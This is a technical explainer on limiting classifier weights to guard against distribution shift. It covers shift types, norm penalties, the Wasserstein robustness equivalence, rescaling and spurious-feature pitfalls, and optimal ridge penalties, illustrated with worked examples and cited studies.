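# Limiting a classifier's weights to protect it against changed data: evidence and accuracy costs

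## Changed data, limited weights and what counts as a cost

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or chest X-rays by whether they show pneumonia. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples. Training adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the classifier's outputs mostly match the labels. Developers then measure its accuracy on examples they held back from training. This accuracy is a good guide to later performance only if the later data resemble the examples, and often they do not. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. One proposed defence is to keep the weights small, or to limit how much the output can change when the input changes.

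In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a different source.

Detectors can perform much worse on new data than on the data they were first tested on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-source detectors of AI-made or AI-altered media on the test data from their original publications, and then on material that users of social media and of a detection website had flagged as suspicious in 2024. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The video detector GenConViT fell from 0.96 to 0.63, and the audio detector AASIST fell from 1.00 to 0.43. Some of this drop is probably due to harder material, since people tended to submit items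 they could not judge themselves. Still, *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a review from September 2026, continues to cite the study's average drops of roughly 45 to 50 percent.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest radiographs pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH ones, and a network could identify which of the two an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set, so recognising hospitals contributed a good deal to the 0.931. The same model reached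 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, neither higher than on the Indiana images.

Hospital identity is a spurious feature, an input that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A limit on the weights is supposed to reduce the damage from such features by making the output change less when a feature changes. The pneumonia network had a mild limit of this sort (weight decay of 0.0001, explained below) but still relied on hospital identity. Zech and colleagues did not train it without the limit or with a stronger one, so their study does not show whether limits help.

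### Score, margin and decision boundary

A classifier with two features is enough to see the idea. Let x₁ measure how cloudy the lungs look and x₂ how bright the left/right marker on the film is, both relative to an average. (Zech and colleagues mention such markers among the image features that gave a hospital away.) A linear classifier computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and answers "pneumonia" when s is above zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where s = 0, in this case a straight line. The margin is the score with its sign arranged so that positive means correct: s for a patient with pneumonia, −s for one without.

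Suppose classifier A has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and classifier B has the score 3x₁ + x₂ − 2. A pneumonia patient with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 gets a score of 5 from both. If a hospital with dimmer markers takes the same radiograph, x₂ drops from 1 to −1. A's score then falls to −3, so A misclassifies the patient, while B's score falls only to 3 and its classification is still correct.

If bright markers really do go with pneumonia in the training hospitals, B may be less accurate there because it makes less use of them. Small weights also don't protect a classifier by themselves. Halving every number in A, including b, halves the weights but leaves the answer for every patient unchanged. The protection depends on how large the margins are relative to the weights, and the mathematical case for small weights relies on this.

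### Three ways for data to change

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y. This distribution can be factored as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y), where the bar means "given". The usual taxonomy, associated with *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), groups shifts by which of these factors changes and which stays the same.

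In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, the correct label for a photograph of a fox is still "fox" when the photograph is blurred and taken at night. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) compares species identification on clean photographs and on images from automatic camera traps. General-purpose models lost between 11.5 and 22.3 percentage points on the camera-trap images, and BioCLIP, a model trained specifically on biological images, lost 18.0. The losses were similar at the level of species, genus and family, which suggests they came more from blur, low light and awkward framing than from the difficulty of telling similar species apart.

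Label shift is a change in how common each label is, P(y), while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x|y), stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but it causes the same symptoms as before. If the score is the log odds of disease, we can use Bayes' theorem to correct for the new frequency by changing b and leaving w₁ and w₂ alone, so limiting the weights is not the obvious remedy. Pure label shift also doesn't change the AUC of a fixed model, because AUC compares sick patients with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each.

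Concept shift is a change in the relation P(y|x). *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. After such a change, an applicant with the same income and debts may be much more likely to default, so the right answer changes although the input does not. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. Limiting the weights can help with some of them, for instance when a spurious feature's relation to the label no longer holds and the limit has kept that feature's weight low.

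According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), shifts in the inputs dominate in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, while changed relations dominate in tables of records, where important variables are often missing. The distinction is not always clear. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the standard measure of a changed relation becomes ill-defined when the two data sets cover different ranges of inputs, because training data that contain nothing like a new input do not determine an old relation to compare with the new one.

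### Norms, penalties and constraints

Limiting the weights requires a single number for their size, called a weight norm. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + …, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, ‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + w₂² + …). Excluding b, classifier A above has an L1 norm of 7 and an L2 norm of 5, while classifier B has an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of about 3.16.

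A weight penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the norm. With the squared L2 norm, training minimises

loss(w) + λ‖w‖₂²

which is the form that Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, write out for language models. The number λ sets the strength. Weight decay, the usual form in neural networks, multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one at each training step. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, gives the update as w ← w(1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate, the size of a training step. The product ηλ therefore matters as well as λ, and a bare value of λ says little about how strong the limit was.

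A weight constraint is a hard upper limit which the weights may not exceed during training, such as ‖w‖₂ ≤ τ for the whole set or |w₁| ≤ c for a single weight. In convex problems, where the loss and the norm are both bowl-shaped, a penalty and a constraint come to much the same thing. If w* minimises the penalised loss, set τ to the norm of w*. Then

loss(w) < loss(w*) and ‖w‖ ≤ ‖w*‖ would give loss(w) + λ‖w‖ < loss(w*) + λ‖w*‖,

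which is impossible, so w* also solves the constrained problem. Kloft, Brefeld and colleagues (2010), in *Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning*, prove this and the converse: under a mild technical condition, every constraint that actually binds corresponds to some penalty strength. The converse does need convexity. *Regularization of ill-posed problems with non-negative solutions* (2018) refers to a counterexample in the non-convex case, and the training of neural networks is non-convex.

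Even where a penalty and a constraint give the same weights, the λ that matches a given τ depends on the data. For one weight with loss (w − 3)² and penalty λw², the minimum is at w = 3/(1 + λ), so λ = 2 gives w = 1, as the constraint |w| ≤ 1 would. If another training set moves the best unlimited weight from 3 to 6, the same penalty gives w = 2 but the constraint still gives 1, so someone who has to promise a maximum weight in advance needs the constraint.

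The Lipschitz constant describes the model's behaviour directly, as the largest change in output per unit of change in input, over all pairs of inputs. For a linear score with distances in the L2 norm, it equals ‖w‖₂. Moving any patient's features by a distance of 1 therefore changes A's score by at most 5 and B's by at most 3.16. If every feature may change by up to 1 at the same time, the L1 norm gives the bound, which is 7 for A and 4 for B. In a deep network, the weights give only an upper bound on the constant, and this bound can be far above the true value.

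### What counts as a cost

The accuracy cost of a weight limit is the in-distribution accuracy lost by adding it to a model that is otherwise the same and equally well tuned. If the unlimited model gets 90 percent of fresh examples right and the limited one gets 88 percent, the cost is two percentage points.

A weight limit that stops a classifier from memorising its training data can raise accuracy even when the data have not changed. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports results for Inception v3, an image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Test accuracy was 59.80 percent without weight decay or other measures against overfitting, and 67.18 percent with weight decay alone. Both runs had been more accurate earlier in training, reaching 63.16 and 72.57 percent respectively, so the gain does not depend on when training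 stopped.

Reports that limiting the weights loses little accuracy, or even gains some, deserve some suspicion. The most common reason is a poorly tuned unlimited model, which loses accuracy for reasons unrelated to the missing limit and so makes the limit look less harmful than it is. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) notes that researchers can easily handicap a baseline this way without meaning to. Tuning made a large difference when Xin compared constant weight decay with a version that weakens during training, in small language models. With the same settings for both, the weakening version led by 0.035 bits per byte, a measure of error in predicting text. After Xin tuned both, the lead was 0.0026, about 7 percent of the original. The surviving share was larger in bigger models, so the remainder is probably real. Both versions limit the weights, so this result shows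 how large tuning effects can be but doesn't measure the value of limits.

The deepfake images are another example. A simple detector retrained on part of the 2024 images had scored 63 percent, barely more than the 61 percent one gets by always answering "fake". Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) took up this detector in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* and reached 81 percent. Not all of the gain came from tuning in the narrow sense, since they retrained whole networks, while the earlier detector had a single trainable layer on top of a fixed network. But anyone who had compared a new method with the 63 percent score would have greatly overestimated the method's benefit.

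A reported accuracy cost can also be low because the developers chose the limit that kept accuracy high. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, by Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, describes the normal procedure as trying several strengths and keeping the one with the best average accuracy on held-out data. If zero is among the strengths, the chosen model cannot do worse than the unlimited model on those data, so the procedure itself ensures that no accuracy cost appears there. The chosen limit may also be too weak to do much about a shift. Castaneda and colleagues found that a moderate L2 penalty helped most of their models and that heavier ones brought no significant improvement, so they concentrated their search on moderate values. That is sensible if the aim is accuracy on the benchmark, but it leaves unexplored the range where a limit would start to reduce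 accuracy and might also protect more. Accuracy on both unchanged and changed data across the whole range of strengths would be far more informative than results at a single chosen strength.

Finally, an average can hide a loss in one group. Balestriero and colleagues trained image networks on ImageNet with varying amounts of weight decay and found that it helped some classes and hurt others. For ResNet-50, a standard network, they tested the hypothesis that weight decay helped each class and rejected it at 95 percent confidence for 30.3 percent of the classes. Pinto and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models trained on film reviews. Raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the average training loss from 0.051 to 0.068, but when every distinct token (a word or piece of a word) counted equally, the loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163. Most of the increase was on rare tokens. These losses were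 measured on the training text, so they show a worse fit to rare tokens but do not establish that predictions on new text are worse.

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever predefined group a model classifies least accurately, is one way to reveal such losses. They matter more under distribution shift, because the mix of groups may change. Suppose a limit raises accuracy from 90 to 91 percent in a group that makes up 95 percent of the training data, and lowers it from 70 to 55 percent in the remaining 5 percent. Average accuracy rises from 89.0 to 89.2 percent, so the reported accuracy cost is negative. Where the two groups are equally common, the same limit lowers the average from 80 to 73 percent.

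## The mathematical case for small weights, and its gaps

The case for small weights starts from the sensitivity of a linear score. If an input x moves by d, the score w·x + b becomes w·(x + d) + b, where w·x is shorthand for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. The change is w·d, whatever x and b are. How large it can get depends on the size of d, and there are several ways to measure that size. For any norm ‖d‖, the dual norm of the weights is the largest change that a move of size 1 can cause:

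‖w‖∗ = max { w·d : ‖d‖ ≤ 1 }

A move of size ‖d‖ can cause at most ‖d‖ times as much, so

|change in score| ≤ ‖w‖∗ · ‖d‖

For a move of any size, the change reaches this bound in some direction. The table gives the dual norm for three measures of size and its values for the two pneumonia classifiers, A with weights (3, 4) and B with weights (3, 1).

| Size of the move | Dual norm of the weights | A | B |
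|---|---|---|---|
| Root of the sum of squared changes (L2) | L2 norm | 5 | 3.16 |
| Largest change in any one feature | L1 norm | 7 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute changes (L1) | Largest absolute weight | 4 | 3 |

A correct decision stays correct as long as the input moves by less than the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. The pneumonia patient had a margin of 5 under both classifiers, so an L2 move must have a length of at least 1 to change A's answer and at least 1.58 to change B's. The dimmer marker moved the patient's input by 2, which exceeds both limits, so the bound guaranteed neither answer. B's score fell by only 2, whereas a move of the same length in the worst direction would have lowered it by 6.3.

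### From one input to a whole population

A distribution shift moves many inputs at once, by different amounts. The Wasserstein distance measures this as the smallest average distance over which one has to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. Moving every patient by 0.5 costs 0.5, and so does moving one patient in ten by 5. Suppose that only the features may move and every patient keeps the original label. Suppose also that training uses one of two common losses, which depend on the margin m:

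hinge loss = max(0, 1 − m)

logistic loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

Then, for any linear classifier,

worst expected loss within distance ε of the training data = average training loss + ε‖w‖∗

Training with a norm penalty of strength ε is therefore the same as training against the worst shift of size ε. This is the strongest theoretical argument for limiting the weights, because developers have trained with norm penalties for decades for other reasons.

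Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an early version for support vector machines, which are classifiers trained with the hinge loss. Their adversary moves the training examples themselves, by distances that add up to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, the worst total loss equals the ordinary total plus c‖w‖∗. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*, let the adversary move the distribution instead of individual examples and proved the equality above for both losses. This made an earlier approximate result for logistic regression exact. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, extended the equality to other losses and worked out which distributions are worst.

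One half of the proof needs only the sensitivity bound. The hinge and logistic losses rise by at most as much as the margin falls, so moving an example by a distance r raises its loss by at most ‖w‖∗r. A shift of size ε therefore raises the average loss by at most ε‖w‖∗. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) builds a more general proof on this step, then shows that the bound is exact if, for every training example, there are sufficiently distant inputs at which the loss has risen at nearly the maximum rate.

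A single training example shows why distant inputs matter. Suppose it has one feature with a weight of 1, its margin is 3, and ε is 1. Moving the whole example by 1 lowers its margin to 2, where the hinge loss is still zero. Moving 1 percent of its probability by 100 is the same average distance, but the moved part has a margin of −97 and a loss of 98, which adds 0.98 to the average loss. Moving 0.1 percent by 1,000 adds 0.998. The limit is 1, which equals ε‖w‖∗. Xu and colleagues allowed only whole examples to move, which is why they needed data that no linear classifier separates.

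So the penalty is most exact for a shift in which a tiny fraction of the population moves extremely far. It also covers a dimmer marker on every film, since moving everyone by ε is within the budget, but it may overstate the damage from that shift. In the one-example case, moving everyone by 1 did no damage.

Other ways of measuring distance give more realistic worst cases. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) analyzes the average loss among the worst-off fraction β of cases, for losses that are linear in the data, such as the negative of the margin. With the order-2 Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances and takes the square root, the worst case adds ε‖w‖∗/√β to that average. For the worst-off 5 percent, this penalty is about 4.5 times as large as for the whole population. The worst-case shift moves each of those cases by about 4.5ε and leaves the rest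 in place. Small weights therefore matter more to someone concerned with the patients a classifier already handles worst.

### What the equality requires

The proof requires unbounded inputs. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues mention pixel intensities, which lie in a known interval, and blood glucose, which cannot be negative. With such limits, the distant inputs used in the proof may not exist. The norm penalty is then only an upper bound on the worst loss, and it guards partly against data that could never occur.

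Because the labels are kept fixed, every distribution within the budget contains the same share of pneumonia patients as the training data, so the theorem does not cover label shift. It does cover changes in what pneumonia patients' radiographs look like, including a spurious feature that reverses its relation to the label, if ε is large enough. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that the usual penalties implicitly treat the recorded labels as exact, which they consider untenable in most applications. They also solve a version of the problem in which changing a label uses a finite amount of the budget. Training then also takes into account each example's loss under the opposite label, minus a term for the label change, so the result is no longer a plain norm penalty.

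The loss may not grow faster than the distance moved. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show that for squared error the worst case is infinite for any Wasserstein distance of order below 2. With order 2 it is finite and equals

(√(mean squared error) + ε‖w‖∗)²

which is not the objective of ridge regression, the standard linear regression with a squared L2 penalty. As the order goes to infinity, the budget becomes a cap on how far each example may move, and the method turns into adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to do the most damage.

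The penalty in the theorem is the norm, and weight decay uses its square. According to Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, no problem of this worst-case form explains the squared penalty, but it leads to the same set of solutions as the strength varies. The conversion follows from setting the derivatives equal. A nonzero solution w of the problem with penalty λ‖w‖₂² also solves the problem with penalty ε‖w‖₂ if

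ε = 2λ‖w‖₂

With λ = 0.01 and trained weights of norm 5, the squared penalty corresponds to a shift of size 0.1. If another training set gives weights of norm 10 at the same λ, it corresponds to a shift of 0.2. A developer can therefore calculate after training how large a shift the penalty protected against, but cannot determine it from λ alone.

None of these results determines how large ε should be for a particular change of hospital. Blanchet and colleagues give a rule for choosing ε, but it addresses sampling error, the difference between a finite training set and the source it came from. Their ε is proportional to 1/√n for n training examples, so a hundred times as much data reduces the penalty to a tenth. The difference between two hospitals does not shrink when one of them collects more radiographs, so a penalty that suits fresh data from the same source may be far too weak for a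 new source, and it falls further short as the training set grows.

### Two features that both equal the label

Suppose the label y is plus or minus 1 and both features equal y, so every input is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). With b = 0, weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give a margin of 1 on every input, so they fit the training data equally well.

If feature one drops to zero, perhaps because a sensor has failed, the weights (1, 0) give every input a score of zero and no longer separate the classes. The weights (0.5, 0.5) still classify every input correctly, with a margin of 0.5.

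The L2 norms are 1 and 0.71, so an L2 penalty would have selected the second classifier. An L1 penalty would not have, since both L1 norms are 1. This agrees with the table of dual norms, where the L1 norm is the right one when every feature may change by the same amount at once. If both features fall by 1 for the positive class, both classifiers give a score of zero. Spreading the weight protects against the failure of one feature but not against a change that affects both equally.

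Spreading the weight can also do harm. If feature two goes from 1 to −2 for the positive class while feature one stays reliable, the weights (1, 0) keep their margin of 1, but the margin for (0.5, 0.5) falls to −0.5. Spreading the weight makes sense when you don't know which feature will fail, but if you know that feature one is reliable, it is better to use that feature alone.

The example also shows how the strength of the penalty matters. With the hinge loss and an L2 penalty, the best weights have the form (a, a), and the objective is

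max(0, 1 − 2a) + ε·√2·a

When ε is below √2, the minimum is at a = 0.5, and the penalty selects the direction of the weights without reducing accuracy. Above √2, the minimum jumps to a = 0, and the classifier gives every input the same score. The switch happens at √2 because this is the distance from each class to the midpoint between them, so a larger ε allows shifts that make the classes indistinguishable. In real data the classes overlap and the transition is more gradual, but a strong enough penalty always produces a classifier that is unaffected by shifts and useless because it gives every input the same score.

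### Dividing the weights by a constant

As the pneumonia example showed, halving all of classifier A's numbers changes no decision. The margin and the dual norm both halve, so the distance the patient can move before the decision changes, which is the margin divided by the dual norm, stays at 1. This is a serious objection to any claim that small weights alone make a classifier robust. A weight norm reported without the margins therefore gives no information about robustness.

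The objection doesn't apply to a penalty during training, but only because the loss fixes the scale of the weights. With the hinge loss, an example adds nothing to the loss once its margin reaches 1. Among weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, those with the smallest norm put the decision boundary farthest from the nearest example, and shrinking them further raises the loss.

The effect of a hard cap on the norm is less clear. In the two-feature example, capping the L2 norm at 0.071 yields weights of about (0.05, 0.05), which give the same decisions as (0.5, 0.5). A cap changes decisions only when it changes the direction of the weights. Under a very tight cap, all margins are below 1, where the hinge loss is linear, so every example counts equally in the fit. With an L2 cap and equally common classes, the weights then point along the difference between the two class averages.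 Whether this direction is more robust than the original one depends on which features separate the averages.

Rescaling the weights can also lower the worst-case loss without changing accuracy. For the earlier weights (1, 0), with shifts measured in the L2 norm, the worst-case hinge loss is ε. For the halved weights (0.5, 0) it is 0.5 + 0.5ε, which is lower whenever ε exceeds 1. By the theorem's measure, the halved weights are therefore more robust to large shifts, although the two classifiers make exactly the same errors under every shift.

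*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that worst-case loss and worst-case error always rank classifiers the same way only if the loss counts errors, up to a scale factor and a constant for each label. The hinge, logistic and cross-entropy losses do not have this form. For each of them and every positive ε, there is a data set with two classifiers such that the one with the lower worst-case loss is wrong almost everywhere under some permitted shift, while the other makes no errors under any permitted shift.

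This happens because these losses are almost the same for a narrow success and a narrow failure. A classifier that is right about every patient by a margin of 0.001 has an average logistic loss of 0.693. One that is wrong about 99 percent of patients by 0.001, and right about the rest by a margin of 10, has a loss of 0.687. Le and colleagues allow classifiers of any form and construct the data to produce their result, so it does not imply that training a linear classifier with a penalty on its weights would choose the less accurate one. But it does mean that guaranteeing the worst-case loss does not guarantee accuracy, so anyone who needs accuracy has to measure it directly.

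### Scale that moves between layers

Many deep networks use the ReLU function, φ(z) = max(0, z), between layers. Because φ(az) = aφ(z) for any positive a, dividing one layer's weights by a and multiplying the next layer's by a leaves the output unchanged. Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that this makes weight decay a poor way to control what a network does.

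The networks 0.5·φ(8x) and 2·φ(2x) both output 4x for positive x and zero otherwise, but their squared weights sum to 64.25 and 8, respectively. The weight decay penalty can therefore fall by almost 90 percent without changing the network's sensitivity to its input.

Liu and colleagues show that, for a given function, this kind of rebalancing minimizes the penalty when all layers have the same L2 norm. Their formula can be used to calculate how much the penalty rises when the function becomes more sensitive. Doubling the weights in one of n layers doubles the output (ignoring the constants that each layer adds), and after rebalancing the penalty is 4^(1/n) times as large. The penalty therefore doubles in a network with two layers but rises by only 7 percent in one with twenty.

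Liu and colleagues call weight decay "ineffective", which is a little too strong. The product of the layer norms bounds the sensitivity of the whole network, and the lowest penalty possible for a given product grows with that product, so weight decay does impose some limit. If the squared weights across n layers sum to S, the product can be at most (S/n)^(n/2). But this limit is loose. Twenty layers with a norm of 2 each have a modest S of 80, and the product of their norms is about a million.

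Their alternative penalises the product of the norms directly, with an added term encouraging sparse weights in each layer. They compared it with weight decay on clean images and on images altered to mislead the network. For a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, accuracy on clean images was 97.66 percent, against 96.98 with weight decay, and accuracy under the stronger of two attacks was 90.09 percent, against 87.68. For a 28-layer network on small photographs, accuracy on clean images was 92.45 percent, against 92.22 with weight decay, but under the stronger attack with the smallest alterations it was 16.71 percent, against 21.25. These experiments are weak evidence about distribution shift, because the new penalty differs from weight decay in two ways and deliberate attacks are not the same as a change of data source. The algebra does not depend on them. For a deep network,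 the sum of squared weights is a bad proxy for sensitivity, and methods meant to guarantee a Lipschitz constant have to control each layer separately.

### A spurious feature on a larger scale

The most damaging gap for the present purpose appears even in a linear model with the right loss and perfect training. Suppose the true feature equals the label, while a spurious feature equals ten times the label, so that the inputs are (1, 10) and (−1, −10). A margin of 1 requires w₁ + 10w₂ = 1. The weights with the smallest L2 norm that satisfy this are

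w = (1, 10)/101 ≈ (0.01, 0.10)

The true feature contributes 1/101 of the margin, and the spurious one contributes the other 100/101. If the spurious feature changes sign in the new data, the score for a positive example becomes

(1 − 100)/101 ≈ −0.98

and the classifier gets every input wrong. The weights (1, 0) would have been unaffected, but their L2 norm is about ten times as large, so the penalty steers training away from them. Other norms do no better. The smallest L1 norm puts everything on the spurious feature, with weights (0, 0.1) and a score of −1 after the change. Minimising the largest weight gives (1/11, 1/11) and a score of −0.82.

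The theorem still holds in this example. No L2 move shorter than about 10 can change a decision of the small-weight classifier, whereas a move of length 1 is enough to change a decision of the classifier (1, 0). But the sign change moves the spurious feature by 20. That is a very large shift in these units, though its cause may be as ordinary as a hospital placing its markers differently. The penalty protects against shifts that are small in the chosen units, and the shifts that occur in practice need not be small in those units.

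Dividing each feature by its typical size, as many developers do before training, removes the factor of ten. The smallest L2 weights are then (0.5, 0.5), and after the sign change every score is zero. This is better than getting every example wrong, but the classifier still can't tell the classes apart. Protection requires a penalty that treats the two features differently. Minimising w₁² + 9w₂² on the rescaled features gives (0.9, 0.1), and the margin after the sign change is 0.8. Someone has to choose the factor of 9, based on a belief that the second feature may move three times as far as the first.

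Xu and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the standard L2 penalty assumes a disturbance that is equally large in all directions, and that where this is false, looking more closely at how the data vary should lead to a better penalty. They suggested splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the differences to choose the norm and strength of the penalty. If the split is random, however, both halves contain the same mixture of hospitals and differ only by sampling error. Detecting that the markers vary between hospitals would require putting different hospitals into different halves, which is possible only with data from more than one hospital and a record of where each example came from.

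## Ridge and anchor regression when the test data differ

The results below are for regression, where a model predicts a number, such as a patient's blood lactate level, instead of a category. They are useful here because with squared error one can calculate the best penalty for a given shift exactly, which nobody can do for a deep classifier. But squared error depends on the overall size of the weights even where a classifier's decisions would not.

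Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

(1/n)·Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖₂²

over n training examples. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, work out the best λ when the test data differ from the training data. In the training data, the best linear prediction is β·x, with a leftover noise variance of σ². The features have a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. In the test data, the covariance matrix is Σ₀ and the coefficients are β₀. If only the covariances differ, this is covariate shift. If only the coefficients differ, it is a form of concept shift. The number of features p and the number of examples n are both large, with a fixed ratio φ = p/n, and the test error then settles at a value given by a formula.

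### The best penalty under covariate shift

Suppose first that the true coefficients have no preferred direction, meaning that they are random, independent and equally variable. The best penalty is then

λ* = φσ²/α²

where α² is the expected sum of the squared coefficients. The test covariance Σ₀ does not appear, so a developer can tune the penalty on data from the training source and use it under any covariate shift. Patil and colleagues warn that such coefficients are generally unrealistic.

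For fixed coefficients, the answer depends on φ. With fewer features than examples, the best penalty is never negative, whatever the test covariance. With more features than examples, it can be. If the training features are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, the risk formula gives a negative best penalty whenever

βᵀΣ₀β > v₀·(‖β‖₂² + (φ/(φ − 1))³σ²)

where v₀ is the average variance of the test features. The left side is the variance of the true signal β·x in the test data. Without noise, the condition says that the signal lies mostly in directions in which the test inputs vary more than average. This is what "alignment" between the signal and the test covariance means.

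Alignment between the signal and the test variance matters because the shift affects the penalty's harm and benefit differently. The penalty shrinks the true signal, which causes error that grows with the test variance in the signal's direction. It also suppresses random errors in the weights, which spread evenly over all directions here, so their effect depends only on the average test variance. If the test inputs vary most in the signal's direction, the harm from shrinking the signal increases by more than the benefit from suppressing random errors.

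### What a negative penalty does

A negative penalty rewards large weights. In the earlier one-weight example, where the minimum is at w = 3/(1 + λ), setting λ = −0.25 gives w = 4, compared with 3 when there is no penalty. At λ = −1 or below, there is no minimum.

With more features than examples, the objective has no minimum for any negative λ, because some combinations of weights can grow forever without affecting the fit to the training data. Patil and colleagues therefore define the estimate by the usual ridge formula,

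w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹y/n

where the rows of X are the training inputs. This keeps w a combination of the training inputs, and it works as long as λ stays above a lower limit that depends on the data.

Larger weights are desirable because an unpenalised model of this kind already shrinks them. When there are 1.5 features per example, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and ridge regression with λ close to zero picks the smallest. If the features are uncorrelated, this solution keeps on average only n/p, or two thirds, of each true coefficient. With unlimited data, a penalty of 0.5 would cause the same shrinkage. A negative λ cancels part of this built-in penalty but adds random error. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) gives a similar account, in which many weak directions in the data act as a positive penalty on the strong ones.

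Patil and colleagues illustrate the sign change with φ = 1.5, uncorrelated training features and a noise variance of 0.01. Neighbouring test features have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. The coefficient vector is half the sum of two unit vectors, along the directions in which the test inputs vary most and least. The variances in those directions add up to 3.33, so the left side of the condition is 3.33/4 = 0.83. On the right, v₀ is 1, ‖β‖₂² is 0.5 and (1.5/0.5)³ is 27, so the total is 0.5 + 0.01 × 27 = 0.77 and the condition holds narrowly.

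Their risk formula gives a best penalty of 0.03 on unshifted data and about −0.004 on the shifted data. Using 0.03 on the shifted data would raise the error from 0.224 to 0.229, or about 2 percent. A penalty of zero would be almost as good as the negative optimum, since the errors differ only in the fourth decimal place. In this example, the shift is a good reason to weaken the penalty but hardly a reason to make it negative. Without noise, the optimum would be about −0.021.

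Patil and colleagues also predicted the numerical value of handwritten digits from 1,000 features, using only 64 training images, and removed more and more digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without fours, 0.00 without threes and fours, and −0.48 without twos, threes and fours. It rose to 1.44 when the ones were removed too, which they attribute to weaker alignment. These results support the theory only loosely, because removing digits also changes how common each label is, so this is not pure covariate shift. They also found the best penalties by minimising test error, which a developer could not do without labelled test data.

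### When the coefficients change

When the coefficients differ between the training and test data, a negative penalty can be best even with fewer features than examples. With unlimited data and uncorrelated features of variance 1, ridge regression gives the weights β/(1 + λ), where β is the vector of training coefficients and λ is the penalty. The best penalty is then −0.5 if the test coefficients are twice as large as the training ones, and 1 if they are half as large.

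The second result fits the original hope for weight limits, that smaller weights are better if relations weaken after training. But the calculation assumes that all relations weaken by the same factor. If only a spurious feature's relation weakens, a uniform penalty strong enough for that feature also shrinks the weights of the reliable ones. A classifier that predicts "positive" whenever w·x exceeds zero would gain nothing from either penalty, since both only rescale its weights. We can therefore infer little about classification accuracy from the sign of the best ridge penalty. The more transferable lesson is that shrinking weights does more harm in directions where the signal is strong and the new inputs vary a lot.

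### Flexible functions and bounded density ratios

The calculations so far were for particular coefficients, whereas Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, seek a guarantee for a whole class of functions. They study kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible function f rather than a linear one and penalises a norm that measures how rough f is. They assume that the true function belongs to the class and is the same in the training and test data, and that no input is more than B times as common in the test data as in the training data.

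Under these conditions an ordinary positive penalty, suitably tuned, is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This means that no other method has a worst-case error that falls faster as the training set grows, even if it uses full knowledge of the test inputs. For one common type of kernel, ignoring constants and logarithms,

best λ ∝ B^(−1/3)·(σ²/n)^(2/3)

test error ∝ (σ²B/n)^(2/3)

If B rises from 1 to 8, the best penalty halves and the error bound quadruples. Losing seven eighths of the training data would increase the bound by the same factor. For a kernel with a fixed, finite number of features, the recommended penalty does not depend on B.

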